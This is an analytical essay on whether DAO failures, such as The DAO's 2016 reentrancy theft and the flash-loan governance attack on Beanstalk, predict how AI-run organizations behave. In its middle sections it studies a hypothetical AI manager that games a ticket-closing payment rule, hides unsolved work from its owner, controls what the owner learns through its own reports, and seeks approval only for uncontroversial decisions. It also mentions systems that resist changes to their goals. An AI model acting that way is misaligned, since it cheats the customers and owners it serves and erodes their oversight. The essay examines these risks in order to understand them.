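# How far DAO failures predict the behavior of AI-run organizations

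## DAOs, AI-run organizations and the reasons for comparing them

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that keeps its treasury (the assets it can spend) and its decision rules in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold assets and transfer them when coded conditions are met. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that none can alter it alone. Members of a DAO vote on how to use the treasury, and code carries out the result. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (Hassan and De Filippi, 2021) traces the modern idea to online forums in the years after Bitcoin appeared, where enthusiasts imagined "decentralized autonomous corporations" that would run without any human involvement.

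An AI-run organization is one in which AI agents make the day-to-day management decisions, whoever owns it. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or messages. These organizations are recent, and the record of their failures is short. DAOs have been failing since 2016, and their code, votes and movements of money are public, so people often cite them as early trials of institutions run by machines. How well DAO failures predict the behavior of AI-run organizations depends on what the two kinds of organization have in common.

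### How a DAO works

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, the blockchain on which The DAO of 2016 ran, gives a simple example of a smart contract in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014). A client agrees to pay a builder $500 for a website and puts the money into the contract, which locks it. When the builder reports that the site is finished and the client agrees, the contract releases the money. If the client disagrees, a judge decides after seven days. The program can hold and release funds, but it cannot determine whether a website is finished, so even this simple arrangement needs a person to settle disputes.

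A DAO makes decisions by letting a large group of people vote. Its founders issue governance tokens, which can be traded and usually carry one vote each, so someone who buys a tenth of the tokens gets a tenth of the votes.

In a hypothetical DAO with one million tokens and a $20 million treasury, a member proposes paying a security firm $200,000. The proposal contains the exact instruction that the contract would carry out, including the amount and address. Holders vote for several days from their wallets (the accounts that hold their tokens), and the contract adds up the tokens on each side. If enough tokens take part and most of them favor the payment, the proposal passes. In many DAOs, a timelock then begins. This is a coded waiting period before the decision is executed, which gives members who dislike the result time to sell their tokens or warn others. When it ends, someone triggers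 the execution and the contract sends the $200,000. A treasurer doesn't have to approve the payment and can't refuse it.

Many decisions do not fit this pattern, because a smart contract cannot brief a lawyer or negotiate a lease. Legal guidance from the Society for Computers and Law treats a passed proposal as a mandate that the DAO can implement either on the blockchain, if smart contracts can make the change, or by instructing third parties to do the work. Many DAOs also keep a multisig, an account that can act only when a set number of named key holders sign, such as four out of seven. A multisig is useful for emergencies and for bills too small to justify a vote, but it also lets a few people act without the wider membership.

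### Buterin's scheme and the collusion test

Buterin wrote his 2014 essay because, he complained, nobody knew what the new terms meant. He classifies organizations by who or what makes the decisions at the center and who or what does the work at the edges.

| | People at the edges | Automation at the edges |
|---|---|---|
| **People at the center** | Ordinary organizations, including decentralized ones | Robots |
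| **Automation at the center** | DAOs | Full AI |

A DAO has "automation at the center, humans at the edges". It exists on the internet and runs by itself, but it hires people for whatever it cannot do. A full AI has automation at both the center and the edges and needs no people. Buterin also required a DAO to have its own capital, which it can use to reward people. This separates it from a file-sharing network such as BitTorrent, which has no capital.

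A DAO is harder to distinguish from what Buterin called a decentralized organization, in which people make the decisions and code records and enforces them. A company could move its share register and board elections onto a blockchain and still be run by its shareholders. Buterin admitted that the distinction was blurry, because controlling all the information someone uses to make a decision is almost the same as making it. He imagined an automated corporation whose data suppliers conspire to feed it false inputs until, under its own rules, sending all its money to one address counts as paying for ten years of computing power.

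His answer was a test based on collusion. Members of either kind of organization can collude to steer it. A decentralized organization is meant to allow this, because the purpose of a vote is to let the larger side have its way. In a DAO, collusion is a flaw, because the outcome is supposed to emerge from participants each following their own interest, with nobody aiming at a particular result. Bitcoin mostly qualified as a DAO by this standard, since users would regard it as an attack if the operators of most of its computing power combined to favor one version of the ledger.

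Buterin described an exception from 2013, when one version of the Bitcoin software accepted a block of transactions that another rejected, and the ledger split in two. The operators of the large mining pools, groups that combine their computing power to add entries to the ledger, agreed in a chat room to support the copy that most users' software could still read. It overtook the other within six hours. The operators had colluded deliberately, and the community accepted it. Buterin concluded that Bitcoin had behaved as a decentralized organization in that episode, and he settled on calling it a DAO with an imperfection in its autonomy.

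By this test, an organization that spends its treasury by token vote falls on the human side of Buterin's line, even though people now call it a DAO, because its purpose is to carry out the combined will of its members. The investor Jesse Walden reached much the same view of the DAOs founded between 2020 and 2022. His *DAOs 2.0* likens them to co-ops, with humans at the center. Buterin has grown critical of the form, and in January 2026 he called token-holder voting inefficient and vulnerable to capture, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026). Capture means gaining control of an organization's decisions and using that control against the people the organization was meant to serve. Counting tokens cannot distinguish capture from an ordinary majority, because the contract adds up the votes the same way in both cases.

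### Who is who in an AI-run organization

An AI-run company that buys from human suppliers and pays human staff is in the same box of Buterin's table as a DAO. It moves toward the full-AI box as agents take over the work at the edges too. His essay describes this progression, starting with a program that rents a server, sells computing services and uses the profit to rent more servers. Later versions find new providers on their own, then upgrade their own software, and then enter new industries. Some of Buterin's contemporaries would not call Bitcoin a DAO because it was "not really smart enough". They reserved the name for something with considerable intelligence of its own, and AI-run organizations come closer to that than most DAOs do.

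When people say "the AI" runs a company, they treat four things that can be separate as one. Suppose a firm opens a shop and puts an AI agent in charge of stock and prices.

- The AI model is the trained system that produces the agent's decisions. The same model may be at work in thousands of other businesses, and its developer may have no connection with the shop.
- The operator is the person or company that sets up and pays for the agent and can change its instructions.
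- The owner is entitled to the profits and bears the losses. Owner and operator are often the same, but an investor might own a shop that a contractor operates.
- The legal entity is the body, usually a company, that the law allows to hold property, sign contracts and be sued.

A DAO has rough counterparts to all of these except, quite often, the legal entity. Smart contracts correspond to the model. The operator is whoever sets up, pays for and can change the code, though there may be nobody who can change it after launch. Token holders are the closest equivalent to owners. Hassan and De Filippi report a dispute over whether a DAO can exist in law apart from the people who run it. The common understanding in 2021 was that it could not, because legal personhood requires identified actors who are responsible for what the entity does.

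### The DAO: a sale, a flaw and a theft

The best-known DAO failure, and one of the earliest, is that of The DAO, a venture capital fund on Ethereum. Christoph Jentzsch wrote most of its code. He worked for Slock.it, a German blockchain company that hoped to get money from the fund. The token sale opened on April 30, 2016 and ran for 28 days. Buyers paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that carried votes. More than 11,000 investors put in about $150 million, and by May the fund held nearly 14 percent of all the ether in existence. It had no managers or employees. Contractors would submit proposals, volunteer curators would check that each proposal was legal and its author was real, and token holders would vote on whether to pay.

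An investor who disliked how things were going could leave by "splitting", a process the developers had deliberately made slow. The investor had to create a "child DAO", a new fund running the same code, and move his or her share of the ether into it. The ether then had to stay there for 27 days.

*A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO*, a paper from May 2016, found that the fund's rules discouraged people from voting when they expected a proposal to lose money, which biased results toward funding. It also found that investors who split were open to attack, and it called for a halt to new proposals until the problems were addressed. On June 12, five days before the attack, Stephan Tual, one of the fund's creators, wrote about a "recursive call" bug in similar software and assured readers that The DAO was not at risk, as the security company WithSecure (2016) recounts.

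It exploited the order in which the splitting function did its work. For an investor who split, the contract calculated a share:

ether moved = (investor's tokens ÷ total tokens) × ether in the fund at the time of the split

It then moved that amount into the child DAO, sent the investor any reward owed from past investments, and finally set the investor's token balance to zero. Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, traced the flaw to this order. On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be a program, which runs when the payment arrives. The attacker's program responded to the reward payment by calling the splitting function again. The first call had not yet reached its last step, so the contract still had the attacker's full balance on record. It calculated the same share, moved it a second time, and sent another reward, which triggered a third call, and so on. This worked even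 though the reward was next to nothing, because the contract made the call even for a payment of zero.

If a fund held 10 million ether, an investor with a thousandth of the tokens would be entitled to withdraw 10,000, but thirty calls nested one inside another would withdraw 300,000. Technical limits held each round to roughly thirty repetitions, and the contract set the balance to zero at the end of the round. Before that happened, the attacker's program transferred the tokens to a second account, so the contract zeroed a balance that was already empty. The attacker then moved the tokens back and began again.

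About 3.6 million ether left the fund within hours, close to a third of what it held. Estimates of the loss in dollars vary. The usual round figure is $50 million, but WithSecure gives $53 million, and Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, gives more than $60 million. Most of the difference probably comes from the price of ether, which fell that day from about $21.50 to $15. The 3.6 million ether comes to $77 million at the higher price and $54 million at the lower one.

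The thief could not yet spend any of the stolen ether because it had gone into a child DAO, where the 27-day wait also applied. Buterin (2016) pointed this out in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* while the theft was still going on. The delay worked like a timelock, although its developers had written it for the launch of new funds, not as a defense against theft. It gave the people who ran and used Ethereum almost four weeks to argue about a response, and they eventually reversed the theft by changing the blockchain itself.

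The same delay trapped honest investors. Anyone who split to escape landed in a child DAO with the same flaw, where the attacker could follow. *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), a post on Hacking Distributed, the blog of researchers who had called for the moratorium, calculated that turning a child fund back into ether took 34 days beyond the first 27, and that replacing its code took at least seven. The post expressed doubt that the attacker would pursue people. Eleven days later, Hacking Distributed reported that he had begun doing so, and that a group of friendly hackers had used the same exploit to move the remaining ether, originally worth around $100 million, out of his reach.

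People disputed at the time whether the withdrawals were theft. Hacking Distributed observed that The DAO had no written specification apart from its code, and so no standard by which to call the withdrawals unwanted. An open letter that claimed to come from the attacker argued similarly. Morris reported that its writer described the split as a feature and the money as rightfully claimed. Both positions rest on what lawyers and programmers call a loophole, an action that a rule permits but its writers did not intend. The investors, though, clearly did not intend to let another investor withdraw the same share thirty times.

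The developers had taken some care, which makes the case more useful as evidence. They had already repaired the reward function in a planned update, and the designer of Ethereum's main programming language had reviewed their code. Daian found that the update would have been vulnerable anyway, because the repaired function and the splitting function were each safe alone but unsafe together. Reviewers can miss this kind of flaw because they tend to check functions one at a time.

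### Grounds for the comparison, and three doubts

The DAO resembles an AI-run organization in a way that matters for safety. In both, software controls money and acts without a person approving each step, following instructions that somebody wrote in advance and could not make complete. Buterin saw a similarity as early as 2016, when he urged people who study blockchain incentives and people who study AI risk to listen to each other. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, lists the theft as *Incident 50*. One set of classifications in that entry labels it a failure of specification, meaning that the system's behavior did not match what its designers intended. Another set includes a note that it is unclear whether The DAO involved any AI. The DAO did not involve AI in today's sense of the term, and the entry is typical of how loosely people draw the parallel.

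One reason for caution in applying DAO failures to AI-run organizations is that AI agents can adapt, while smart contracts follow fixed code. The DAO paid the same claim repeatedly because its code could not detect that anything was wrong, and it could not easily be corrected. According to Hacking Distributed, the fund could not be moved into new code with its accounts intact, and one account holding a few million dollars would have had to be written off. An AI agent that reads its own bank statement might stop after the second payment, but it might also be persuaded to make a payment that no smart contract would make. The DAO record alone is not enough to tell whether adaptability would prevent more failures than it causes.

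Most DAOs have people behind them. If token holders, developers and multisig signers make the real decisions, then a DAO's troubles with low turnout or a dominant investor are evidence about shareholders and committees. The voting bias in the moratorium paper, for example, arose from the incentives of human voters, and an AI manager that answers to a single owner has no voters. Hassan and De Filippi leave open how autonomous a DAO has to be. In the strong sense, it operates without any human intervention, and in the weak sense, it does not depend on the whims of a small group. A DAO that meets only the weak standard, or neither, is a poor model for an AI manager.

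The last doubt is that the attack came from outside The DAO's management. The thief had to hold tokens to split, so he was formally a member, but he had no part in managing the organization. The contract managed it, and the contract had no aims of its own, so it could not have looked for a loophole. An AI agent does pursue aims, so an AI manager may itself exploit a gap in its organization's rules. Outsiders will presumably attack AI-run organizations too, but a record made up entirely of outside attacks would still be little help in predicting whether a manager will act against its owner.

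All three doubts concern what "predict" means here. A DAO failure predicts something about AI-run organizations if its cause is also present in them. Failure rates do not carry over, so if a tenth of DAOs lost their treasuries, it would not follow that a tenth of AI-run companies would too. The exact bug in The DAO could not occur in a shop whose agent pays by bank transfer, because a bank does not run the payee's program halfway through a payment. But the shop might have the broader fault, which is a payment rule that allows more than its writers intended and that nobody can change in time.

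## The theoretical case: fixed rules, adaptive agents and who looks for loopholes

Using DAO failures to predict how AI-run organizations will behave is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of such arguments: two things are alike in some known respects, one has a further feature, and so the other plausibly has it too. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid argued that other planets might well have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

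### A standard for judging the analogy

The economist John Maynard Keynes named the parts of an argument by analogy in 1921, and the philosopher Mary Hesse later built on his terms. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities. For example, DAOs and AI-run organizations both use software that moves money without a person approving each payment. The negative analogy is the set of known differences, such as an AI agent's ability to change course when something looks wrong. The neutral analogy covers features of DAOs that may or may not have a counterpart in AI-run organizations, such as how easily a rich outsider can buy control.

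Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy. The encyclopedia compares swans with line segments. "Has the same color as" has the same logical properties among swans as "is the same length as" has among line segments, but nobody should conclude that line segments of equal length gather in groups because swans of the same color do. A similarity can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in Antarctica's frozen lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago and less like Antarctica than it is today, but ancient Mars is the better candidate because cold hinders life.

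Hesse required a causal link between the known similarities and the feature being inferred, and she rejected any analogy in which the two cases differ in an essential respect. According to the encyclopedia, both conditions are slightly too strict. Benjamin Franklin knew of no causal link when he correctly predicted that lightning would strike pointed metal rods. He relied on twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory. Paul Bartha's version is more flexible. It requires the person making the argument to explain how the known similarities are connected to the further feature in the familiar case, and it rules out any critical difference, meaning one that would break that connection in the new case. Whether a difference is critical therefore depends on the conclusion. John Norton doubts that any general rule can determine whether an analogy holds. He thinks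 each analogy depends on local facts, which people have to check case by case.

In The DAO, the connection between automation and loss had four parts:

- The splitting rule allowed a withdrawal that nobody had intended.
- The contract carried out whatever the rule allowed.
- Somebody with the necessary skill went looking for the gap.
- Nobody could correct the code in time.

An AI agent's ability to adapt is a critical difference when predicting whether an AI manager would pay the same claim thirty times, but it doesn't affect the more modest conclusion that the manager's budget rules will contain gaps. The encyclopedia also distinguishes analogies that make a conclusion more probable from those that only show it deserves investigation. Theory alone supports little more than the second kind of analogy between DAOs and AI-run organizations.

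### Buterin's argument that the two fields share a problem

On July 4, 2016, less than three weeks after the theft from The DAO, Buterin published a short essay on what AI risk researchers and cryptoeconomics researchers could learn from each other. Cryptoeconomics is the design of blockchain systems that use cryptography and financial incentives to keep participants honest. Buterin argued that both groups were trying to regulate "a very complex and very smart system" with a simple one that is hard to change once it exists.

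His example from AI was an instruction to cure cancer. A superintelligent system might conclude that the most reliable method was to kill everyone who could get it. If its designers prohibited killing, it might freeze everyone instead. In both cases the system would satisfy the instruction as written but defeat its purpose.

His main example from blockchains was keeping a single agreed ledger. A fixed algorithm has to reward the people who maintain the ledger for supporting one consistent history, although they can bargain and conspire in ways the algorithm cannot detect. He put The DAO's splitting function in the same class because its developers intended one use and the software permitted another. He half-seriously described AI safety as agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, and cryptoeconomics as agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ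 of 150.

Buterin thought the two fields could also share remedies. Some DAO developers were planning to give curators enough power to rescue a fund from an attack but too little to do serious damage themselves, which he compared to research on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. He also recommended that separate teams build the same component, so that one team's mistake would not end up in every version. Another remedy was formal verification, in which one program proves that another has a certain property, such as being unable to take a certain kind of action in less than seven days. Buterin acknowledged that nobody could prove "honesty" in general. Formal verification could prove that an AI-run organization's payment system will never send more than a set amount in a day, but not that the AI manager will spend the money wisely.

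In 2021 a reader reposted the essay on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. One commenter objected that people do not have to govern AI with an inflexible system. The commenter argued that a fixed objective function is an assumption of certain forecasts, though the world might one day agree to run one permanently. Another participant answered that the "simple and dumb" system in Buterin's comparison is humanity, from a superintelligence's point of view.

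Buterin's IQ figures support this answer, since the agents with an IQ of 150 are presumably people. But people are not inflexible, so the answer explains why the controlling side would be simple but not why it would be inflexible. In an AI-run organization, the operator can usually rewrite the agent's instructions in an afternoon, which The DAO's developers could not do with their code. The shared problem survives in a weaker form, because even rules that can be changed cause trouble if the people responsible for them work more slowly than whoever is looking for the gaps. Laws take years to change, a signed contract binds a company until it expires, and an owner who seldom looks at the accounts will not know that an instruction needs rewriting.

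### How the roles change places

A DAO is a simple system surrounded by smart people: token holders, traders and thieves. An AI-run organization reverses this arrangement, because the AI agent that makes its decisions is the smart party, and the simple system around it consists of the agent's mandate (the written statement of what it should achieve), its budget rules and the law. Buterin's 2014 table doesn't show this difference because it puts both kinds of organization in the same box.

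In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay he labeled as speculation, Scott Alexander considered how an organization with fixed rules could become one run by AI. He observed that The DAO was limited to a few simple actions because algorithms could not make many difficult business decisions. He then imagined a programmer connecting a DAO-style fund to a successful machine-learning investor, so that people could send in money and get back more, with no humans in between.

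Alexander pointed out that ordinary corporations already look for loopholes in regulations and sometimes take over the regulator. He expected automated corporations to be worse, since they would have only the ethics that someone had managed to program into them. If a government banned such a corporation from paving over the Amazon, the corporation would look for a way around the ban, and a sufficiently intelligent one would always find it. This conclusion depends on the manager wanting profit and treating every rule as an obstacle. Alexander did not claim to know that AI managers would be like that, and he did not expect the future to look like his essay.

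His comparison with ordinary corporations also shows where to look for precedents. A company whose executives exploit their bonus scheme is a better precedent for a disloyal AI manager than The DAO is, because whoever exploits the rule is also in charge. The DAO is more relevant to cases where an outsider exploits a rule that the organization has no way to avoid following.

Outsiders and the AI manager can both exploit an AI-run organization at the same time. Buterin noted in 2014 that programs able to run a business by themselves would be among the hardest things to create, partly because their surroundings are hostile. For example, a dishonest web host could find the copies of a self-running computing service on its machines and replace them with copies that cheat, and the service would have to detect the cheating copies and cut them off. An AI manager similarly needs to detect false invoices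 from suppliers, and nothing prevents it from using the same skill to look for loopholes in its own budget rules.

### A rule that pays for closed tickets

Suppose a software company pays a support desk $5 for every customer request the desk marks as closed. In one month 1,000 requests arrive, and the desk has time to solve 600. The desk earns $3,000 if it solves and closes those 600, and $5,000 if it closes all 1,000 without solving any.

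If the company uses a smart contract to pay freelancers under the scheme, the contract releases $5 each time a ticket's status changes to "closed". The contract will never close a ticket to collect the fee, because it neither seeks money nor makes plans. But if a freelancer writes a short script that closes every ticket, the contract will pay the whole $5,000.

Unlike the smart contract, an AI manager running the desk with instructions to increase its income could write that script itself, or it could recognize that the company wants problems solved, decline to use the loophole and tell the company about it.

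The company might try to fix the rule by refusing to pay for any ticket that the customer reopens within a week. Suppose 30 percent of customers with an unsolved problem reopen their ticket in that time, and customers with a solved problem never do.

| What the desk does | Problems solved | Income under the original rule | Income under the repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 600 and leaves 400 open | 600 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
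| Closes all 1,000 unsolved | 0 | $5,000 | $3,500 |
| Solves 600 and closes the other 400 unsolved | 600 | $5,000 | $4,400 |

Under the original rule, the desk gains nothing by solving a problem, since a closed ticket pays the same either way. The repair makes solving 600 tickets worthwhile again, but the desk still earns most by closing the other 400 unsolved. An adaptive manager could do better than the table suggests by learning which customers rarely complain and leaving their problems unsolved. If it found 400 who never reopened a ticket, its income would return to $5,000 under the repaired rule. A freelancer's script would keep losing 30 percent of those fees until someone rewrote it.

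### What incomplete contracts add

Economists and lawyers have studied rules of this kind for decades, mostly in contracts between people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that work to AI. It starts with an ideal, the complete contingent contract, which states what the hired party will receive for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because the drafters cannot foresee every situation, covering even those they do foresee takes time and money, and a court could never verify some of the facts that matter. For example, an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but it does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

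People also leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate later or to let a third party decide once more is known. The judge in Buterin's website contract is such a third party. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield trace the flawed goals that designers give AI systems to the same causes, and call these flaws "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". This gives the analogy the common cause that Hesse and Bartha ask for. The developers who wrote The DAO's splitting rule and an owner who writes a mandate for an AI manager face the same limits on what they can foresee, describe and verify.

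The two cases differ in what happens when someone reaches the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on boxes. A human mover walks around the vase even if the contract doesn't cover vases. The mover knows that courts and custom add implied terms to the agreement, and that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed.

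A smart contract, like the robot, has the express terms and no access to implied ones, which is why people could argue that the thief had only used The DAO as written. An AI manager might behave like the robot or the mover. To behave like the mover, it has to predict what the people around it would regard as wrong, and count that judgment against an action when it chooses what to do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat these two abilities separately. A manager with only the first could be worse than one with neither, because it would know that customers object to having their tickets closed unsolved and could use that knowledge to hide what it had done.

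A longer list of rules would not replace these abilities. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, the mover should perhaps let the vase break, unless the patients hold the vase sacred. Such judgments require an agent that adapts to circumstances, so the flexibility that lets a manager exploit a gap in the rules also lets it fill one sensibly. The theory does not predict which will happen more often. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote in 2018 about systems trained on explicit rewards, and they described reading community norms as an ability researchers still had to build.

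They do identify when trouble is likely. They call an AI system "weakly strategic" when its stated goal differs from what people want, because the system and the people are then in effect playing a game against each other, even if the system has no elaborate plans. A "strongly strategic" system would also manipulate people or resist changes to its goal. The manager that closes tickets unsolved is weakly strategic. A smart contract is not strategic at all, so its failures can show where the gaps in a rule are, but not how hard a manager will look for them.

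Rewards can also distort work when some parts of a job are easier to measure than others. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a strong reward for the part that is easy to measure draws effort away from the rest. Teachers who earn more when test scores rise will teach to the test, so a fixed salary may be better. Other economists describe a repair shop that paid its mechanics for completed repairs, which gave them a reason to recommend unnecessary ones. By the same reasoning, the software company should consider a flat monthly fee. With human staff, this might mean that less work gets done. An AI manager does not need a bonus to work, so its owner may be able to drop the payment per ticket with less loss of output. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider widening the reward to reflect the success of the whole business, much as an owner's profit does. For the desk, this could mean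 crediting the manager when customers renew their subscriptions.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the practical capacity to do so. The owner of the support desk can dismiss the AI manager at any time, but if everything the owner knows about the tickets comes from the manager's reports, the manager has most of the real authority. In The DAO, by contrast, anyone could read the code and watch the balance fall, but nobody in the organization had the right to stop a payment.

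An owner might therefore want a manager that asks for approval, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an agent's willingness to ask could be a sign that its goals match its owner's. But they see a weakness in counting requests, because an agent could ask often about decisions where it expects agreement or has little to lose, and make the contentious ones alone.

### Institutions that need people

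If a manager orders human support staff to close 1,000 tickets unsolved, some of them may refuse, resign or tell the customers. This is a safeguard that no contract mentions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that economies and governments have a similar safeguard. They serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without human work and cooperation. As AI replaces human labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.

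"Gradual Disempowerment" describes a process that does not require any AI system to seek power. Machines only have to become more competitive than people in one role after another. The paper argues that the changes in the economy, culture and politics could reinforce one another until people had permanently lost their influence over the institutions that govern their lives.

*Ascended Economy?* describes a small-scale version of this process. Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families and its chief executive wants a yacht. The company replaces each of them with software or robots, and each replacement increases profit. In the end an automated fund owns the company, which sells batteries only to trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies.

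Alexander doubted that the separation would become complete. The first companies have to sell to people and get their money from them, so every later company should serve human demand at least indirectly. He thought this could fail by accident, for example if a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from any human customer and each served the next slightly wrongly. If he is right, people would keep some influence as owners and customers after losing it as workers, though mainly those with money to invest or spend.

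DAOs provide only partial evidence about this, because they automate the treasurer's job and leave most other work to people. Their failures can therefore show what happens when an organization removes the person who could refuse a payment. A human treasurer who received the same claim thirty times would probably have stopped paying and called to check.

For the wider argument, a DAO's failures are better evidence than its recoveries, because an organization's need for people hinders the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear. If a DAO neglects its members even though it depends on them, an organization that does not need its members has less reason to treat them well. But a DAO that changes course because its workers threaten to leave offers no reassurance to the customers of a company with no employees. The reversal of The DAO theft also depended on people, who had to agree on it and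 carry it out.

Even an AI-run company without employees needs other people's services, starting with a bank. In the LessWrong discussion of Buterin's essay, one participant argued that an AI system could take part in the economy through any payment service open to software, though cryptocurrency could make its payments harder to block. Someone replied that banks demand identity documents, which a program does not have, but that a program can hold cryptocurrency and hire people with it unaided. Neither a DAO nor a single automated shop can test the claim of gradual disempowerment, which is about whole societies. A single shop that treats its customers badly can lose them to a competitor, but the claim concerns a world in which the competitors have automated too.

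Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario includes feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence but ignores feedback that would slow it, such as political conflict. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Jedlička adds that people act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Opposition to AI could therefore become strong well before AI can replace the people who oppose it.

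This is a serious objection to any forecast of steady decline, since workers who expect to lose their bargaining power can use it while they still have it. Jedlička lists social mechanisms and draws historical comparisons that he calls mainly heuristic, but he does not estimate how often resistance would succeed. The objection applies best to institutions that already employ people. The staff of a support desk can strike when the owner proposes to install an AI manager, but a company that starts with AI agents in every job has no staff who could strike, and its customers can only take their business elsewhere.

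## What records of attacks on DAOs show about outsiders and capture

The theft from The DAO exploited a flaw in code, but most recorded incidents since then have involved votes, voters or the markets where people buy votes. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) catalogs 28 incidents from 2016 to March 2024. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines the same incidents to determine whether different voting rules would have prevented each one.

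### Finding and sorting the incidents

Feichtinger and colleagues searched the web for papers, audits, news articles, blog posts and tweets about attacks on DAOs, and asked experts in the field. They included every incident they found on four blockchains. Their catalog therefore contains only cases that somebody noticed and made public. If the last active member of a forgotten DAO quietly emptied its treasury, the theft would probably be missing.

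Some entries are not attacks in the usual sense. Tally, a website people use to vote in many DAOs, had a bug from April to August 2021 that recorded votes against a proposal as votes in favor. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance activated the voting rights of Uniswap tokens it held for customers, and later called this an accident.

The catalog sorts methods into four categories:

| Category | Method | Incidents |
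|---|---|---|
| Bribery | Paying for votes without buying the tokens | 4 |
| Token control | Buying, borrowing or already holding enough tokens to win a vote | 14 |
| Human-computer interaction | Exploiting voters' habits or the websites they use, for example by disguising a proposal | 9 |
| Code | Exploiting a flaw in the voting contract or in software connected to it | 9 |

The numbers add up to more than 28 because eight incidents combined methods. One was the 2023 attack on Synthetify, a DAO that had been inactive for months. The attacker bought more governance tokens than the three largest holders had together, then submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months to find out whether anyone was watching. Nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then submitted another proposal containing a hidden instruction to withdraw the DAO's funds, and it passed after seven days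 without opposition.

DAOs often pay security firms to audit their contracts. Feichtinger and colleagues found that almost all the serious flaws in audit reports were in the code, whereas most real incidents exploited human or economic weaknesses. In a typical audit finding, Keep3r's contract let members vote again on the same proposal without subtracting their earlier vote. An auditor looking for such flaws could have approved Synthetify's voting contract, since it counted the votes correctly.

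The audit sample was small, though audits that found nothing critical had the same emphasis on code. Some of the difference may also exist because audits work as intended, since flaws that auditors find and developers fix never become incidents. The comparison shows that audits leave out a large class of attacks, but not that code matters less than voters.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the catalog. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process*, found 16,427 DAOs with at least one proposal. Dividing that by the catalog's 28 incidents gives about one incident for every 590 DAOs, but the two studies cover different blockchains, and Ma and colleagues excluded DAOs that vote outside the blockchain. More than 14,000 of their DAOs came from XDAO, a platform for setting up DAOs quickly. Feichtinger and colleagues concluded that smaller DAOs tend to be at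 greater risk, and a theft from a small DAO is less likely to make the news.

### What a takeover costs

An attacker who wins a single vote may be able to take everything the voting contract controls. The attack pays when those assets are worth more than the votes cost:

profit = assets seized − (price paid for votes − money from reselling them) − fees

Feichtinger and colleagues use a simpler warning sign. They compare the money needed to buy enough votes with the value of the treasury, excluding the DAO's own tokens because their price is likely to fall once an attack becomes known.

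Suppose the hypothetical DAO with one million tokens and a $20 million treasury keeps $5 million of it in ether and $15 million in its own tokens, which trade at $30. Members usually cast about 80,000 votes, so an attacker buys 100,000 tokens to outvote them. The purchase pushes up the price, so the attacker pays $36 per token on average, or $3.6 million in total. After the theft, the price drops to $6 and the attacker resells the tokens for $600,000. The votes have cost a net $3 million, so the attacker makes $2 million on the ether alone, before fees.

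If members usually cast 200,000 votes, the attacker might need 220,000 tokens at an average price of $45. After the attacker resold the tokens, the votes would have cost about $8.6 million, and the attacker would lose about $3.6 million overall. Higher turnout protects a treasury even if voters never discuss security, because an attacker has to buy more tokens.

Borrowing can remove most of the cost of capturing a DAO. Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a token designed to keep a steady price. On April 17, 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which a program takes out and repays within one blockchain transaction. The lender needs no collateral, because the whole transaction fails if the loan is not repaid. The loan gave the attacker two-thirds of the votes, and Beanstalk had an emergency function that let a majority of that size execute a proposal immediately. The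 attacker could therefore borrow, pass a proposal whose text described a donation to Ukraine, take the assets and repay the loan before anyone else could respond.

Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million, so a DAO's members can lose much more than an attacker gains. The weakness was already known in February 2020, when researchers warned MakerDAO, another stablecoin issuer, that someone could use a flash loan to win a vote and steal about $500 million. That October, a project called BProtocol used a flash loan to speed up a vote on a MakerDAO proposal, and MakerDAO added safeguards. A delay between a proposal and the start of voting is enough to stop someone from voting with a flash loan, since the borrower has to repay it before voting begins.

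The attackers of Indexed Finance had to buy their votes. The DAO ran investment portfolios, and interest in it had declined after a hack in 2021, but its timelock contract still held assets. On November 16, 2023, an attacker spent ten hours buying tokens, proposed to take control of the timelock, voted for the proposal and sold the tokens. A founder asked members to vote against the proposal, and they narrowly defeated it. The early sale had left the attacker with too few tokens to keep the proposal alive, so anybody could have canceled it, but nobody did.

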